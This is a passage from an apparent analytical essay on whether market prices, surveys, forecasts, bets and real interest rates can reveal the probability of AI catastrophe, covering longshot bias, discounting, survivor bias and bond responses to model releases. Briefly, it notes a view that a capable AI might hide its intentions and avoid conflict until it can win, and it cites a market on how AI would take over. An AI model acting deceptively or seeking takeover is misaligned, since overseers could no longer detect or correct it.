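| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Tech | −20.7% | −18.9%* |
| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8%* |
| Finance | −2.6%* | −72.4% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% |
| Sports | +2.4%* | +18.1%* |

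Only politics and crypto show clear longshot losses on both measures. The main exception is sports, which accounts for more than half of the resolved contracts. Its return per dollar is very uncertain, with an interval from −75% to +111%.

Weather contracts show a large loss or a large gain, depending on the measure. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examined 2,189 daily contests over the highest temperature in one of ten cities. Contracts costing up to 10 cents were about 0.9 percentage points too expensive two days before the day's peak temperature, but slightly too cheap by the last few hours. The error was larger for contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents, which were about 10 points too expensive six hours before the peak. This is the opposite of the usual pattern, in which favourites are too cheap.

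Qiu and Qiu also tested whether betting against the overpriced longshots would have been profitable. In July 2026, such bets placed one to two days ahead would have won 97.8% of the time but still lost 0.13% before fees, because each losing bet lost far more than a winning bet earned. The study is small and covers one kind of question, but it shows that a longshot bias can exist without offering much profit to people who bet against it.

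### Why would anyone overpay?

Bettors may overpay for longshots because they enjoy a small chance of a large win, as people do with lottery tickets, even when they know they will probably lose. Alternatively, they may overestimate small probabilities. Snowberg and Wolfers point out that simple bets on the winner can't separate the two explanations, since either can fit any pattern of returns under suitable assumptions about bettors' tastes or mistakes.

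To separate them, Snowberg and Wolfers used combination bets such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order. Odds of 4 to 1 on one horse and 9 to 1 on another imply chances of 1 in 5 and 1 in 10. If the first horse wins, the second horse's chance of beating the rest is 0.1/0.8, or 1 in 8. Bettors who judge the two steps separately should therefore put the exacta at 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40, which is 39 to 1. For the reverse order, the same method gives 1/10 × 2/9 = 1/45, or 44 to 1. The actual odds for such pairs averaged 39 to 1 and 44 to 1.

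A taste for risk predicts shorter odds, because bettors would pay extra for any bet with such a large possible win. The theory that bettors overestimate probabilities came closer to the actual price for 58% of 197,551 exactas, and for 71% of bets on the first three horses in order. This is good evidence against a simple taste for risk, but only if bettors judge one step at a time. If they instead overestimate the probability of the whole combination, the two theories again predict the same prices.

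Ottaviani and Sørensen, as summarised by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, offer an explanation based on private information. If thousands of people with independent information favour the same outcome, their agreement is strong evidence that it will happen. But the odds reflect only the share of the money on each side, which can be the same whether ten people or ten thousand are betting. As a result, the favourite is too cheap and the longshot too expensive, and the bias grows as more informed people bet. Polymarket's results fit this prediction. Longshots lost 28.7 cents per dollar in the quarter of the data with the most previous trading, compared with 4 to 7 cents in the other three quarters.

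Buyers might also lose because the people selling to them know more. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) looked for informed trading in 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found the most in contracts about a single person or company. One contract asked whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl, and members of his stepson's fraternity reportedly bet on No after hearing about the family's plans. Makers lost money to these informed takers but finished $29,274 ahead because other takers overpaid for Yes.

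Bartlett and O'Hara found that Yes contracts about one person or company were overpriced at every price level. This error differs from longshot bias, but either could raise the price of a Yes contract on a catastrophe. Their results suggest that makers profit mainly from takers' optimism and don't need better information about the outcome.

The last explanation combines disagreement with fees. It comes from a model by Whelan, which Bürgi and colleagues adapt to Kalshi. In this model, people with the most extreme beliefs accept existing offers immediately, while people with milder beliefs post offers and wait for a better price. Those who accept offers therefore overpay by a few cents, which is a large share of the price of a cheap contract, so they can lose heavily on longshots even if the average belief is correct.

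But if the average belief were correct, makers would profit from the takers' extreme beliefs, and on Kalshi makers also lost money on cheap contracts. Disagreement and fees were therefore not enough to fit the data. Bürgi and colleagues had to assume that people also overestimate small probabilities, according to the formula

average belief = true probability + β × (50% − true probability).

The best fits had β between 0.06 and 0.12. The paper settles on 0.09 and calls the bias modest, which is fair for most events. For very rare events the bias is large, since people would on average believe that an event with a true probability of 1% had a probability of 5.4%. The model also assumes that people disagree by the same number of percentage points about rare events as about likely ones. This assumption seems doubtful, and it affects how much makers should earn on cheap contracts.

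The Polymarket data rule out several simple versions of these explanations:

- **Fees alone.** Longshots lost 5.2% per contract even in markets with no reported fee.
- **Beginners' mistakes.** Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted accounts into five groups by experience, and every group lost on longshots. The most experienced lost 22% per dollar.
- **A small group of thrill-seekers.** The tenth of accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases by value. They lost 22% per dollar and the others lost 20%, so most of the losses fell on people without the habit. A mild taste for risk shared by nearly everyone is still possible.

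The explanation that people overestimate small probabilities has the best support from racetrack and Kalshi data, but it does not fit Polymarket well. If people mainly misjudge very unlikely events, the errors should be largest at the lowest prices. On Polymarket, with every contract counted equally, the error below 10 cents never exceeded about half a percentage point, while contracts at around 35 cents paid out 5.9 points less often than their prices implied. The theory also does not explain why sports would be an exception. Several causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary by market.

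### Correcting a 5-cent price

Suppose a contract on some AI disaster costs 5 cents, and an analyst wants to remove the longshot bias from that price. The analyst can use the formula q = p(1 + R), but the result depends on which average return is used for R.

| Average return applied | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, below 10 cents: −60% | 2.0% |
| Polymarket, per dollar: −19.3% | 4.0% |
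| Polymarket, per contract: −6.3% | 4.7% |
| Polymarket, per event: +4.1% | 5.2% |

The uncertainty in Polymarket's return per dollar alone would allow a probability anywhere from 2.7% to 5.4%. These averages also cover every price below 10 cents, and the typical contract in them may be much cheaper than 5 cents. Polymarket's longshot buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents for contracts that paid out about 0.94% of the time.

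Estimates for prices near 5 cents also differ. On Polymarket, with every contract counted equally, the error at that price was at most about half a percentage point, which implies a probability between 4.5% and 5%. On Kalshi, the straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to the prices of Yes contracts implies a probability of 3.4% for a 5-cent contract. It also gives −0.7% for a 1-cent contract, so it fails at very low prices.

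One could also correct the odds instead of the price. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate the power to which one should raise the odds implied by a price, as in extremizing. A power of 1 means that no correction is necessary. On Kalshi, the average power rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Applied to a 5-cent contract, 1.32 gives 2.0%. But the power for contracts more than a month from closing was 1.73 in politics and 0.96 in entertainment, which would give 0.6% and 5.6%. (These calculations use only the power and leave out a second term in Le's formula, which allows for a general tendency to overprice or underprice Yes.)

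An AI question that runs for decades does not belong to any of these groups. Le's estimates predicted poorly when tested on a subject left out of the calculation, and AI catastrophe has no resolved contracts to include. Polymarket's tech category, perhaps the closest, covers events such as a product launch next month, which has little in common with human extinction by 2100. The average over events is weighted toward cryptocurrencies, the subject of about two-thirds of Polymarket's events.

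The difference in time is just as large. Bürgi and colleagues used Kalshi prices from no more than ten days before closing, and Le's longest category begins at one month. The choice of closing dates can also reverse a result. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only Polymarket contracts scheduled to close at least 90 days before their data ended, the average longshot contract went from a loss of 6.3% to a gain of 30.7%. A contract that runs until 2100 also makes buyers wait decades for payment, which can change its price independently of longshot bias.

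The same beliefs in the row of five can produce a price of 20, 12.2 or 1.0 cents, depending on the traders' attitudes to risk. Kalshi's correction would turn the 1-cent price into a probability of 0.4%, but the 60% loss doesn't apply to prices of 12.2 or 20 cents. Correcting only the lowest price would also increase the gap between the highest and lowest figures from twentyfold to fiftyfold, even though the beliefs hadn't changed.

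Even a perfect correction would give only how often similar contracts pay out, not the traders' average belief, which Manski showed can differ from the price. Someone who sees a 5-cent price on an AI catastrophe has reason to suspect that the price is too high, but no good basis for replacing it with 2% or any other exact figure.

### Are survey answers inflated too?

Survey respondents don't pay fees, trade against better-informed people or enjoy the chance of a large win, so none of these can explain why their answers might be too high. The obvious candidate is that people overestimate small probabilities. Snowberg and Wolfers cite laboratory studies in which people were bad at telling small probabilities from tiny ones and priced both about the same. Such people might give the same answer for 0.1% and 0.01%. The very large gap between percentage and 1-in-X answers in the XPT's public survey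 also suggests that many people have no firm sense of scale for small probabilities.

Suppose that survey respondents overestimate small probabilities as much as traders do in the Kalshi model. With β at 0.09, five respondents who should answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% would instead answer 4.5%, 4.6%, 5.4%, 13.6% and 50%. The median would rise from 1% to 5.4%, and the mean from 12.2% to 15.6%. These are close to ESPAI's median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, but the five starting answers are invented, so the resemblance doesn't show that ESPAI's respondents overestimated in this way.

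Some survey answers are also direct evidence against applying the formula to surveys. The formula implies that nobody would ever answer below 4.5%, yet the median XPT superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Running the formula backwards would turn ESPAI's 5% into 0.5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% into a negative probability.

Longshot bias in markets therefore makes it more plausible that some survey answers are too high, but it can't show by how much. Researchers could measure the inflation directly by asking the same people, in the same format, about many rare events whose outcomes will soon be known.

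## Can a market price an event after which nobody can collect?

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* lists risk neutrality, common priors, competitive trading, no fees and enough liquidity as the conditions for reading a contract's price as a probability. For a contract on AI catastrophe, a dollar must also be worth the same whether or not the event happens. Election contracts meet this condition because a dollar buys the same groceries whoever wins. After an AI catastrophe, a dollar might buy far less, or the person who won the bet might be dead.

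### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Take a trader who puts the probability of an event at q, and for whom a dollar is worth m times as much if the event happens as if it does not. The trader is otherwise risk-neutral. A Yes contract bought at price p wins 1 − p dollars, each worth m, if the event happens, and loses p dollars if it does not. The trader breaks even when

q × m × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × p,

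and solving for p gives

p = qm / (qm + 1 − q).

The odds implied by the price are m times the odds the trader believes. Reading p as if m were 1 gives what economists call the risk-neutral probability, which matches the trader's credence only if m is 1.

| Event | Credence | m | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Anything below 100% | 0 | 0 |
| AI takeover after which money buys little | 20% | 0.1 | 2.4% |
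| Disaster that leaves survivors poor | 2% | 8 | 14% |

Someone who saw only the last two prices would think the poverty disaster is about six times as likely as the takeover, but the trader thinks it is a tenth as likely.

Economists usually derive m from how much people can afford to consume. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) does this for a programme of artificial cooling that might suddenly stop. People would be poorer after the stop and would value each dollar more, so investors price it as if it were more likely than it is. They price an event that makes people richer as if it were less likely. In the simplest models of this kind, a disaster that halves consumption gives an m of 2 if relative risk aversion is 1, and 8 if it is 3. The 2% credence in the table would produce a price of 3.9% with an m of 2, compared with 14% with an m of 8.

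These models assume that money still works. As disasters get worse, m first rises as survivors grow poorer, then falls once banks and exchanges stop working, and reaches zero when nobody is left. A price read as a probability can therefore be far too high for a bad disaster and far too low for a worse one.

The next table applies this to the row of five. It assumes equal wealth, the same m for everyone, and the three kinds of trader from before.

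| Value of a dollar in the catastrophe (m) | Risk-neutral, stake everything | Log utility | Constant absolute risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 40% | 28.9% | 7.6% |

An analyst who knew m could reverse the calculation, but no source gives m for AI risk. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) lists AI risk among the risks that investors can often hedge only partly, and says that a unique risk-neutral measure is unrealistic for such risks. Stock market crashes are easier to handle because options on the market trade every day, but *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) still has to assume a level of risk aversion to convert option prices into crash probabilities.

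### The wait until 2100

In June 2026, Dillard's *Manifold Creator* page showed a play-money price of 14% for AI wiping out humanity before 2100. If the same contract traded at that price on an exchange that used real money and paid no interest on deposits, a No contract would cost 86 cents and pay a dollar in about 74 years, a return of 0.2% a year. In a bank account at 4%, the 86 cents would grow to more than $15 over the same period. At that rate, a dollar certain to arrive in 74 years is worth about 5.5 cents today, so a No contract is worth only 5.5 cents to someone who is sure humanity will survive.

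Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, add the delay before payout to Manski's model of risk-neutral traders. Let p be the price of a Yes contract that pays one dollar, q a trader's probability that the event happens, and b the number of future dollars the trader wants in exchange for one dollar now. The trader buys Yes only if q is above pb, buys No only if 1 − q is above (1 − p)b, and otherwise doesn't trade.

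With b at 1.1 and a price of 20 cents, people buy Yes if they think the probability is above 22% and No if they think it is below 12%. The gap below the price is wider because a No costs 80 cents, which ties up more money. Having to wait for a payout therefore tends to deter more sceptics than believers, which pushes a low price up.

For the extinction contract at 4% interest, b is about 18. Nobody should pay more than 5.5 cents for either side, so at any Yes price between 5.5 and 94.5 cents, both the sceptic and the pessimist do better to keep their money in the bank. The sceptic therefore has no reason to push a price of 14 cents down, and because m is zero, the pessimist has no reason to push it up.

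Page and Clemen tested the milder version of this prediction on 1,787 contracts from Intrade, a former exchange. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents 87.4%. The gap between price and payout rate was larger when more than 100 days remained. It was largest for political contracts, which paid out 10.9% of the time when priced at 20 cents. Waiting may not fully explain the result for political contracts, since Page and Clemen think political markets may attract more traders who try to manipulate the price.

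The longest of these contracts ran for 649 days, which is too short to justify extending the measured bias to 2100. However, some buyers paid more than 1/b, which no buyer in the model would do. Page and Clemen suggest that some of these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to send a message through the price, and that such people may be the only ones left trading at extreme prices. On a real-money extinction contract, they would be the only ones trading at almost any price.

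Even a short wait for payment can make a market price overstate risk. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) models prices as expected payoffs discounted for the time that money stays locked up. Its examples include Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. At 4% interest, a No contract that pays $1 in a year is worth about 96 cents today, even if the event is impossible. A reader who ignored the interest would take that price to mean the event had a 4% chance of happening. An exchange can fix this by paying interest on deposits, but interest would not help the holder of a Yes contract on extinction, who would not be alive to collect.

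### Play money and points

Manifold's traders bet a play currency called mana, so they don't give up bank interest, but a bet that runs until 2100 still ties up mana they could use in other markets. The only way to profit from a Yes on extinction is to sell it later to someone who will pay more. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several such markets, including one on how AI would kill everyone, where "gradual resource monopolization" was ahead of an engineered pandemic. A commenter called them "mana-weighted polls", which seems right to me, because the price reflects what traders want to say, and traders with more mana have more influence on it.

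Metaculus rewards forecasters with a score. The formula for prices also applies to any scoring rule that would otherwise reward honesty, where m is now the weight a forecaster gives to a score earned if the event happens, relative to one earned if it does not. For extinction m is zero, so a forecaster who cared only about points would answer as close to zero as the site allows. But jzima's extinction question opened in 2017 and resolves in 2100, when someone who answered it at 20 would be 102, so hardly anyone can be answering for the sake of that score.

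Waiting has the opposite effect on forecasts of disasters that people survive: it pushes them up. A question about whether something will happen by 2100 can resolve Yes next year, but it can't resolve No until 2100. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and that if it happens, it will be in about ten years. The score for Yes would then arrive 64 years before the score for No. If the forecaster discounts future points at 4% a year, the Yes score counts about 12 times as much, and the answer that maximizes their expected discounted score is 11%.

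Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, looked for this effect in the records of 202 Metaculus forecasters. They compared questions that resolve on a fixed date, such as elections, with questions that can resolve Yes early. When forecasters said 25%, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the others 17.1%. The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared answers from the same forecaster and balanced the topics.

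People might also overestimate the chance of sudden events, whatever the reward. As evidence against this, Hoga and Lehmann cite a small set of questions about whether something will *not* happen, where the forecasts were too low, as they would be if forecasters were impatient. Half the forecasts were for less than four months ahead. The effect of impatience should grow with the horizon, but most of the long-range questions have yet to resolve.

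Hoga and Lehmann think the best remedy is to ask about a fixed date and give out all scores on that date. This would not help with extinction, because nobody would be left to receive a score.

The figures may still be informative, because people often tell the truth without any reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which people on fixed pay reported more truthfully than people rewarded for how their answers related to one another's. The rewarded group learned to coordinate on false answers. Hoga and Lehmann also think that a preference for honesty explains why forecasters distort their answers much less than they could. A trader on Manifold who buys Yes at 14% may well be sincere, since they would gain so little by pretending.

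People can answer honestly without doing any research, however. In the experiment with fixed pay, participants only had to report something they already knew. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* also describes an experiment in which participants had to guess which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from that box. People with a real bet on the answer did the most extra work, people on fixed pay did the least, and those who worked more guessed better. I would therefore treat the extinction figures on Manifold and Metaculus like the results of a typical opinion poll, as mostly honest but not very carefully researched. Unlike in a good poll, the participants are self-selected.

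### Paying the pessimist first

The best-known workaround is to pay the pessimist in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date, even if AI has taken over.

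Both now have something to gain, but the bet is also a 13-year loan. If r is the yearly interest rate after inflation, it breaks even at a credence of

q = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 on the same date. This bet appears in the table as a four-year loan.

| Real interest rate | Break-even credence, 2017 bet | Break-even credence, 2026 bet |
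|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

Caplan described the first bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. If Yudkowsky would otherwise have borrowed at 6%, and Caplan's savings earned 1%, both could gain even if they agreed that the risk was zero. The second bet is better evidence of beliefs because the wait is shorter, so Colbourn is in effect borrowing at 19% a year or more. That makes little financial sense for someone who thinks survival is very likely.

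Even a well-designed bet shows only that one person's probability is above a threshold and the other's is below it. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another prepaid bet, on survival to the end of 2027. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and put "doom" at about 90% if it came, while the other party guessed that the chance of extinction was one in ten million per year. Both would have accepted terms like those of Caplan's second bet, but so would two people who believed 60% and 30%.

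Caplan adds that pessimists who meant what they said would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. That may be a fair challenge to someone who puts the risk at 90%, but it is a poor test of someone who puts it at 20%. A person who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe before the loan is due, and borrows a dollar for four years at 5%, expects to repay 97 cents on average. The expected gain is three cents, and there is an 80% chance of surviving and owing the full debt.

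Prepaid bets are also hard to turn into a market. The optimist is making an unsecured loan to somebody who expects never to repay it. The optimist pays first so that the pessimist can spend the money before the catastrophe, and requiring the pessimist to deposit collateral would prevent that.

### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Traders could still collect on a contract about an AI disaster that kills a thousand people. One could therefore run contracts on disasters of several sizes and extrapolate from their prices to the chance of extinction. The death tolls of wars and epidemics roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of at least x deaths falls by the same factor each time x is multiplied by ten.

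The line has to extend far beyond the prices used to draw it. Suppose a contract on at least 1,000 deaths costs 30 cents and one on at least 100,000 deaths costs 10 cents. The chance falls by a factor of three as deaths rise a hundredfold, and continuing that trend to eight billion deaths gives 0.7%. If the second contract cost 15 cents, the result would be 2.7%, and at 5 cents it would be 0.06%. A five-cent change in one price therefore moves the result by a factor of four or eleven, and thin trading or longshot bias could easily cause a five-cent error. The value of money also changes as deaths rise, since m may be close to 1 for a thousand deaths and well above 1 for a hundred million.

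A larger objection is that the chance of extinction may not follow the trend extrapolated from smaller disasters. Many of the people who worry most expect a capable AI system to avoid open conflict until it can win. In that case, we could learn little from small accidents about the chance of a takeover. Others think that a world with few small accidents is probably one with good control over AI. The extrapolation assumes that the second group is right, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. Contracts on small disasters are useful in themselves, but I wouldn't rely much on an extinction figure derived from them.

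### Betting on a later opinion

A market can also pay according to the result of a later survey. In May 2026, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* gave a 69% chance that the median answer to ESPAI's five-outcome question would be above 5% in the next survey. Winners can collect soon, so traders have a reason to get it right. But the 69% is a forecast of researchers' answers, so every problem with the survey also affects the market. Since many respondents pick round numbers, the median could easily be exactly 5% again, and the market would then resolve No even if researchers had become more worried.

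Another Manifold market, *If humanity survives to 2100*, is meant to produce a more accurate figure by having experts in 2100 judge, with hindsight, how high the estimate should have been in 2023. It stood at 38% with 17 traders. Besides the long wait, the problem is that experts can answer only if humanity survives, which biases the result downward. Suppose AI is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 1% risk, or dangerous, with a 50% risk. The right estimate today is 25.5%. But humanity is more likely to reach 2100 if AI was fairly safe, so if the experts can tell which case was true, their expected answer is only 17.4%.

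*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay forecasters without learning the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has some chance of ending. Everyone except the last few then earns money according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one. The last few get a flat fee, which removes their reason to mislead. The idea is that the final forecaster has seen everybody's information, so their forecast can stand in for the truth.

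Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof requires risk-neutral forecasters who start from the same beliefs and hold separate pieces of evidence. People who disagree about AI risk mostly do not share starting beliefs. If the last forecaster is picked at random from the row of five and will stick to their own credence, everyone else profits most by forecasting the mean, 12.2%, whatever they believe themselves.

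Experimental evidence on markets that pay traders according to the market's own closing price is limited. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reports one trial in which such markets were as accurate as ordinary ones at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, though many participants had failed a test of their understanding of the rules. In another trial, with 78 people, such markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

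### Ordinary questions about AI

A contract that never mentions catastrophe can have the same problem. Suppose a trader gives some AI milestone a 50% chance by 2030, and thinks there is a 40% chance that everyone dies before the winners can spend their money if it happens, and no such danger if it doesn't. Yes then has a 30% chance of paying usable money and No has a 50% chance, so the trader breaks even at a price of 30/80, or 37.5%.

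More generally, let s₁ be the chance of surviving to spend the money if the event happens, and s₀ the chance if it does not. The break-even price is

p = q s₁ / (q s₁ + (1 − q) s₀).

A contract's price reflects the probability of the event given that the trader survives. An extinction contract is the extreme case, because extinction cannot have happened if the trader is alive to collect.

Prices of contracts on protective policies are biased in the other direction, upward. A pessimist might give a worldwide halt to AI development a 10% chance, and put their own chance of survival at 90% with a halt and 50% without one. That person should pay up to 16.7 cents for a Yes.

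The distortion is large only if traders are very worried. If the first trader put the danger at 5% instead of 40%, the price would be 48.7%, which is hard to distinguish from 50%.

Great wealth can also distort a price. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager that five people made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it would not. If a dollar is worth the same either way, MacAskill's side needs a credence of 20% to break even. A single year of 15% growth would raise that only to about 22% under log utility. But if such growth began a boom that made a dollar worth a tenth as much to them, they would need a credence of 71%.

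## What do interest rates, share prices and insurance reveal?

People who expect human extinction can't expect to collect on a bet that it will happen, but they can act on their belief by spending money now instead of saving it. People who expect to be very rich in twenty years also have less reason to save. If enough people saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore propose using long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) to infer whether investors expect AI to cause human extinction or to raise world economic growth above 30% a year, since either expectation should raise those rates.

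### The saver's condition

Suppose someone can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real rate r. They are indifferent when the dollar is worth as much to them now as the repayment will be, allowing for impatience and for the chance that they won't live to receive it:

u′(C₀) = (1 − δ) × u′(C₁) × (1 + r) / (1 + ρ).

Here u′(C) is the value of one more dollar to someone who consumes C, and C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next. Impatience is ρ, and δ is the chance that humanity dies out during the year. If consumption grows at a rate g, each extra dollar becomes less valuable, by an amount that depends on relative risk aversion γ. For small numbers the condition simplifies to

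r = ρ + δ + γg.

Chow and colleagues' benchmark sets impatience at 1% and γ at 1. The real interest rate is then 2% if growth is 1%, and 31% if growth is 30%.

A yearly extinction risk of one percentage point raises the rate by one point. The next table treats the five figures in the row as chances of extinction within ten years, with the risk spread evenly over the period.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Addition to the ten-year real rate |
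|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 points |
| 0.1% | 0.01 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1.05 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points |
| All five people, spending equal amounts | 1.3 points |

The last row assumes log utility, under which the mean belief of 12.2% determines the interest rate, much as it determined the price in the betting market. Most published figures would have too small an effect on the rate to notice. For example, Manifold's 14% by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would add 0.2 percentage points.

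Disasters that people survive have the opposite effect, because survivors would badly need their savings. If everyone sees a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves consumption but leaves government bonds intact, the real rate falls by about one percentage point when γ is 1 and by nearly seven when γ is 3. When γ is 1, the effects of a 1% yearly risk of extinction and a 1% yearly risk of such a disaster would roughly cancel out, leaving the real rate about where it would be if people expected neither.

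### Do rates behave this way?

Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the argument using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries. When expected growth over ten years rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. Expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. If real rates rise by half a point for each point of expected growth, the 31% benchmark would fall to about 17%.

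The evidence on extinction is less direct, because it comes mostly from individuals whose own life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, but they don't show how much fear of extinction would change a national interest rate.

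The ten-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By 2 December 2026 it was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Much of the rise was recent. *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, 2026) attributes all of the past year's 0.90-point rise in the nominal ten-year yield to the real rate, and *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that real rates also account for most of the rise since late February.

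The increase since 2022 is 1.3 points, the same amount that the row of five would add. Investors' fear of extinction could explain it, but so could higher growth expectations or more government borrowing, which leaves savers with more bonds to absorb. Monetary policy can also raise real rates for a few years, because prices adjust slowly when a central bank raises its rate. Chow and colleagues use long-term rates to reduce this problem, but a ten-year rate still includes those years.

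They reply that growth of 30% would outweigh every other influence. That is a good answer to whether investors are nearly certain of an imminent boom, since a rate of 2.9% is far below both 17% and 31%. But a 10% chance of extinction would move the rate by about one point, so the reply does not help detect a risk of that size.

Saving behaviour is just as hard to interpret. People who foresee either riches or the end of the world might save less, and Americans now save a smaller share of their income than at almost any time on record. But the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* (2026) finds no sign that households are preparing for a richer or poorer future. It suggests that AI affects spending through the stock market, which rose 80% between November 2022 and late July 2026.

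### Different mixes, the same rate

Even if AI were the only influence on interest rates, we could not tell from them whether investors expected explosive growth or extinction. Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and ordinary growth is 1%, so the ten-year real rate is normally 2%. Expectations about AI then raise it to 2.9%. In the table, explosive growth means ten years at 30%, which makes everyone almost fourteen times as rich.

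| Chance of extinction within ten years | Chance of explosive growth | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 0 | 2.9% |
| 4% | 5% | 2.9% |
| 0 | 9.4% | 2.9% |

A saver who becomes fourteen times as rich has almost as little use for an extra dollar as one who dies. The interest rate therefore limits the combined probability of these two outcomes, to about 9% in this example, but does not show how likely each one is.

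Even that limit depends on a guess about impatience, which nobody can observe directly. An interest rate of 2.9% would allow for up to a 17% chance of extinction if impatience were zero, but none if impatience were 1.9%.

### What happens when a new model comes out

Comparing rates shortly before and after news about AI avoids some of these problems, because impatience and government debt change little in a few weeks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had become more worried about extinction or more hopeful about growth.

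To test whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time when measured within 15 trading days of a release, and 13% of the time when measured within 30. The drop was concentrated around 17 dates when Metaculus users moved their forecast dates for general AI earlier.

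They also checked whether changing odds of extinction were the whole explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked bond of the same maturity both become worthless if humanity dies out. A change in those odds multiplies both prices by the same factor, so their ratio should not change. For bonds of nine years or longer, the ratio did change, so something else must have changed as well, perhaps expected inflation.

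Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model to translate the fall in yields into beliefs. In the model, each release would have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Alternatively, each release would have lowered the yearly growth investors expected by 0.049 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.93% per year, or at least 26% per decade. It is hard to believe that investors in 2022 thought the chance was that high, and Andrews and Farboodi turn to other explanations. For example, AI might enrich people who save a large share of their income, or improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

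The result also depends on which releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found that the direction in which the Metaculus forecast had moved made no meaningful difference. This weakens the case that investors were responding to the pace of AI progress itself. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to the term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds.

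Economists also disagree about whether rates should rise when people expect AI to speed up growth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth because the richest will later control the most AI labour. In that model, one-year rates rise to 10–16%. In a newer model by the same economist, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero. The later result depends on people differing in what they own and how they earn. If automation threatens the incomes of those who buy safe bonds, they will want more of them even when the economy is growing quickly.

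### Who could correct the price?

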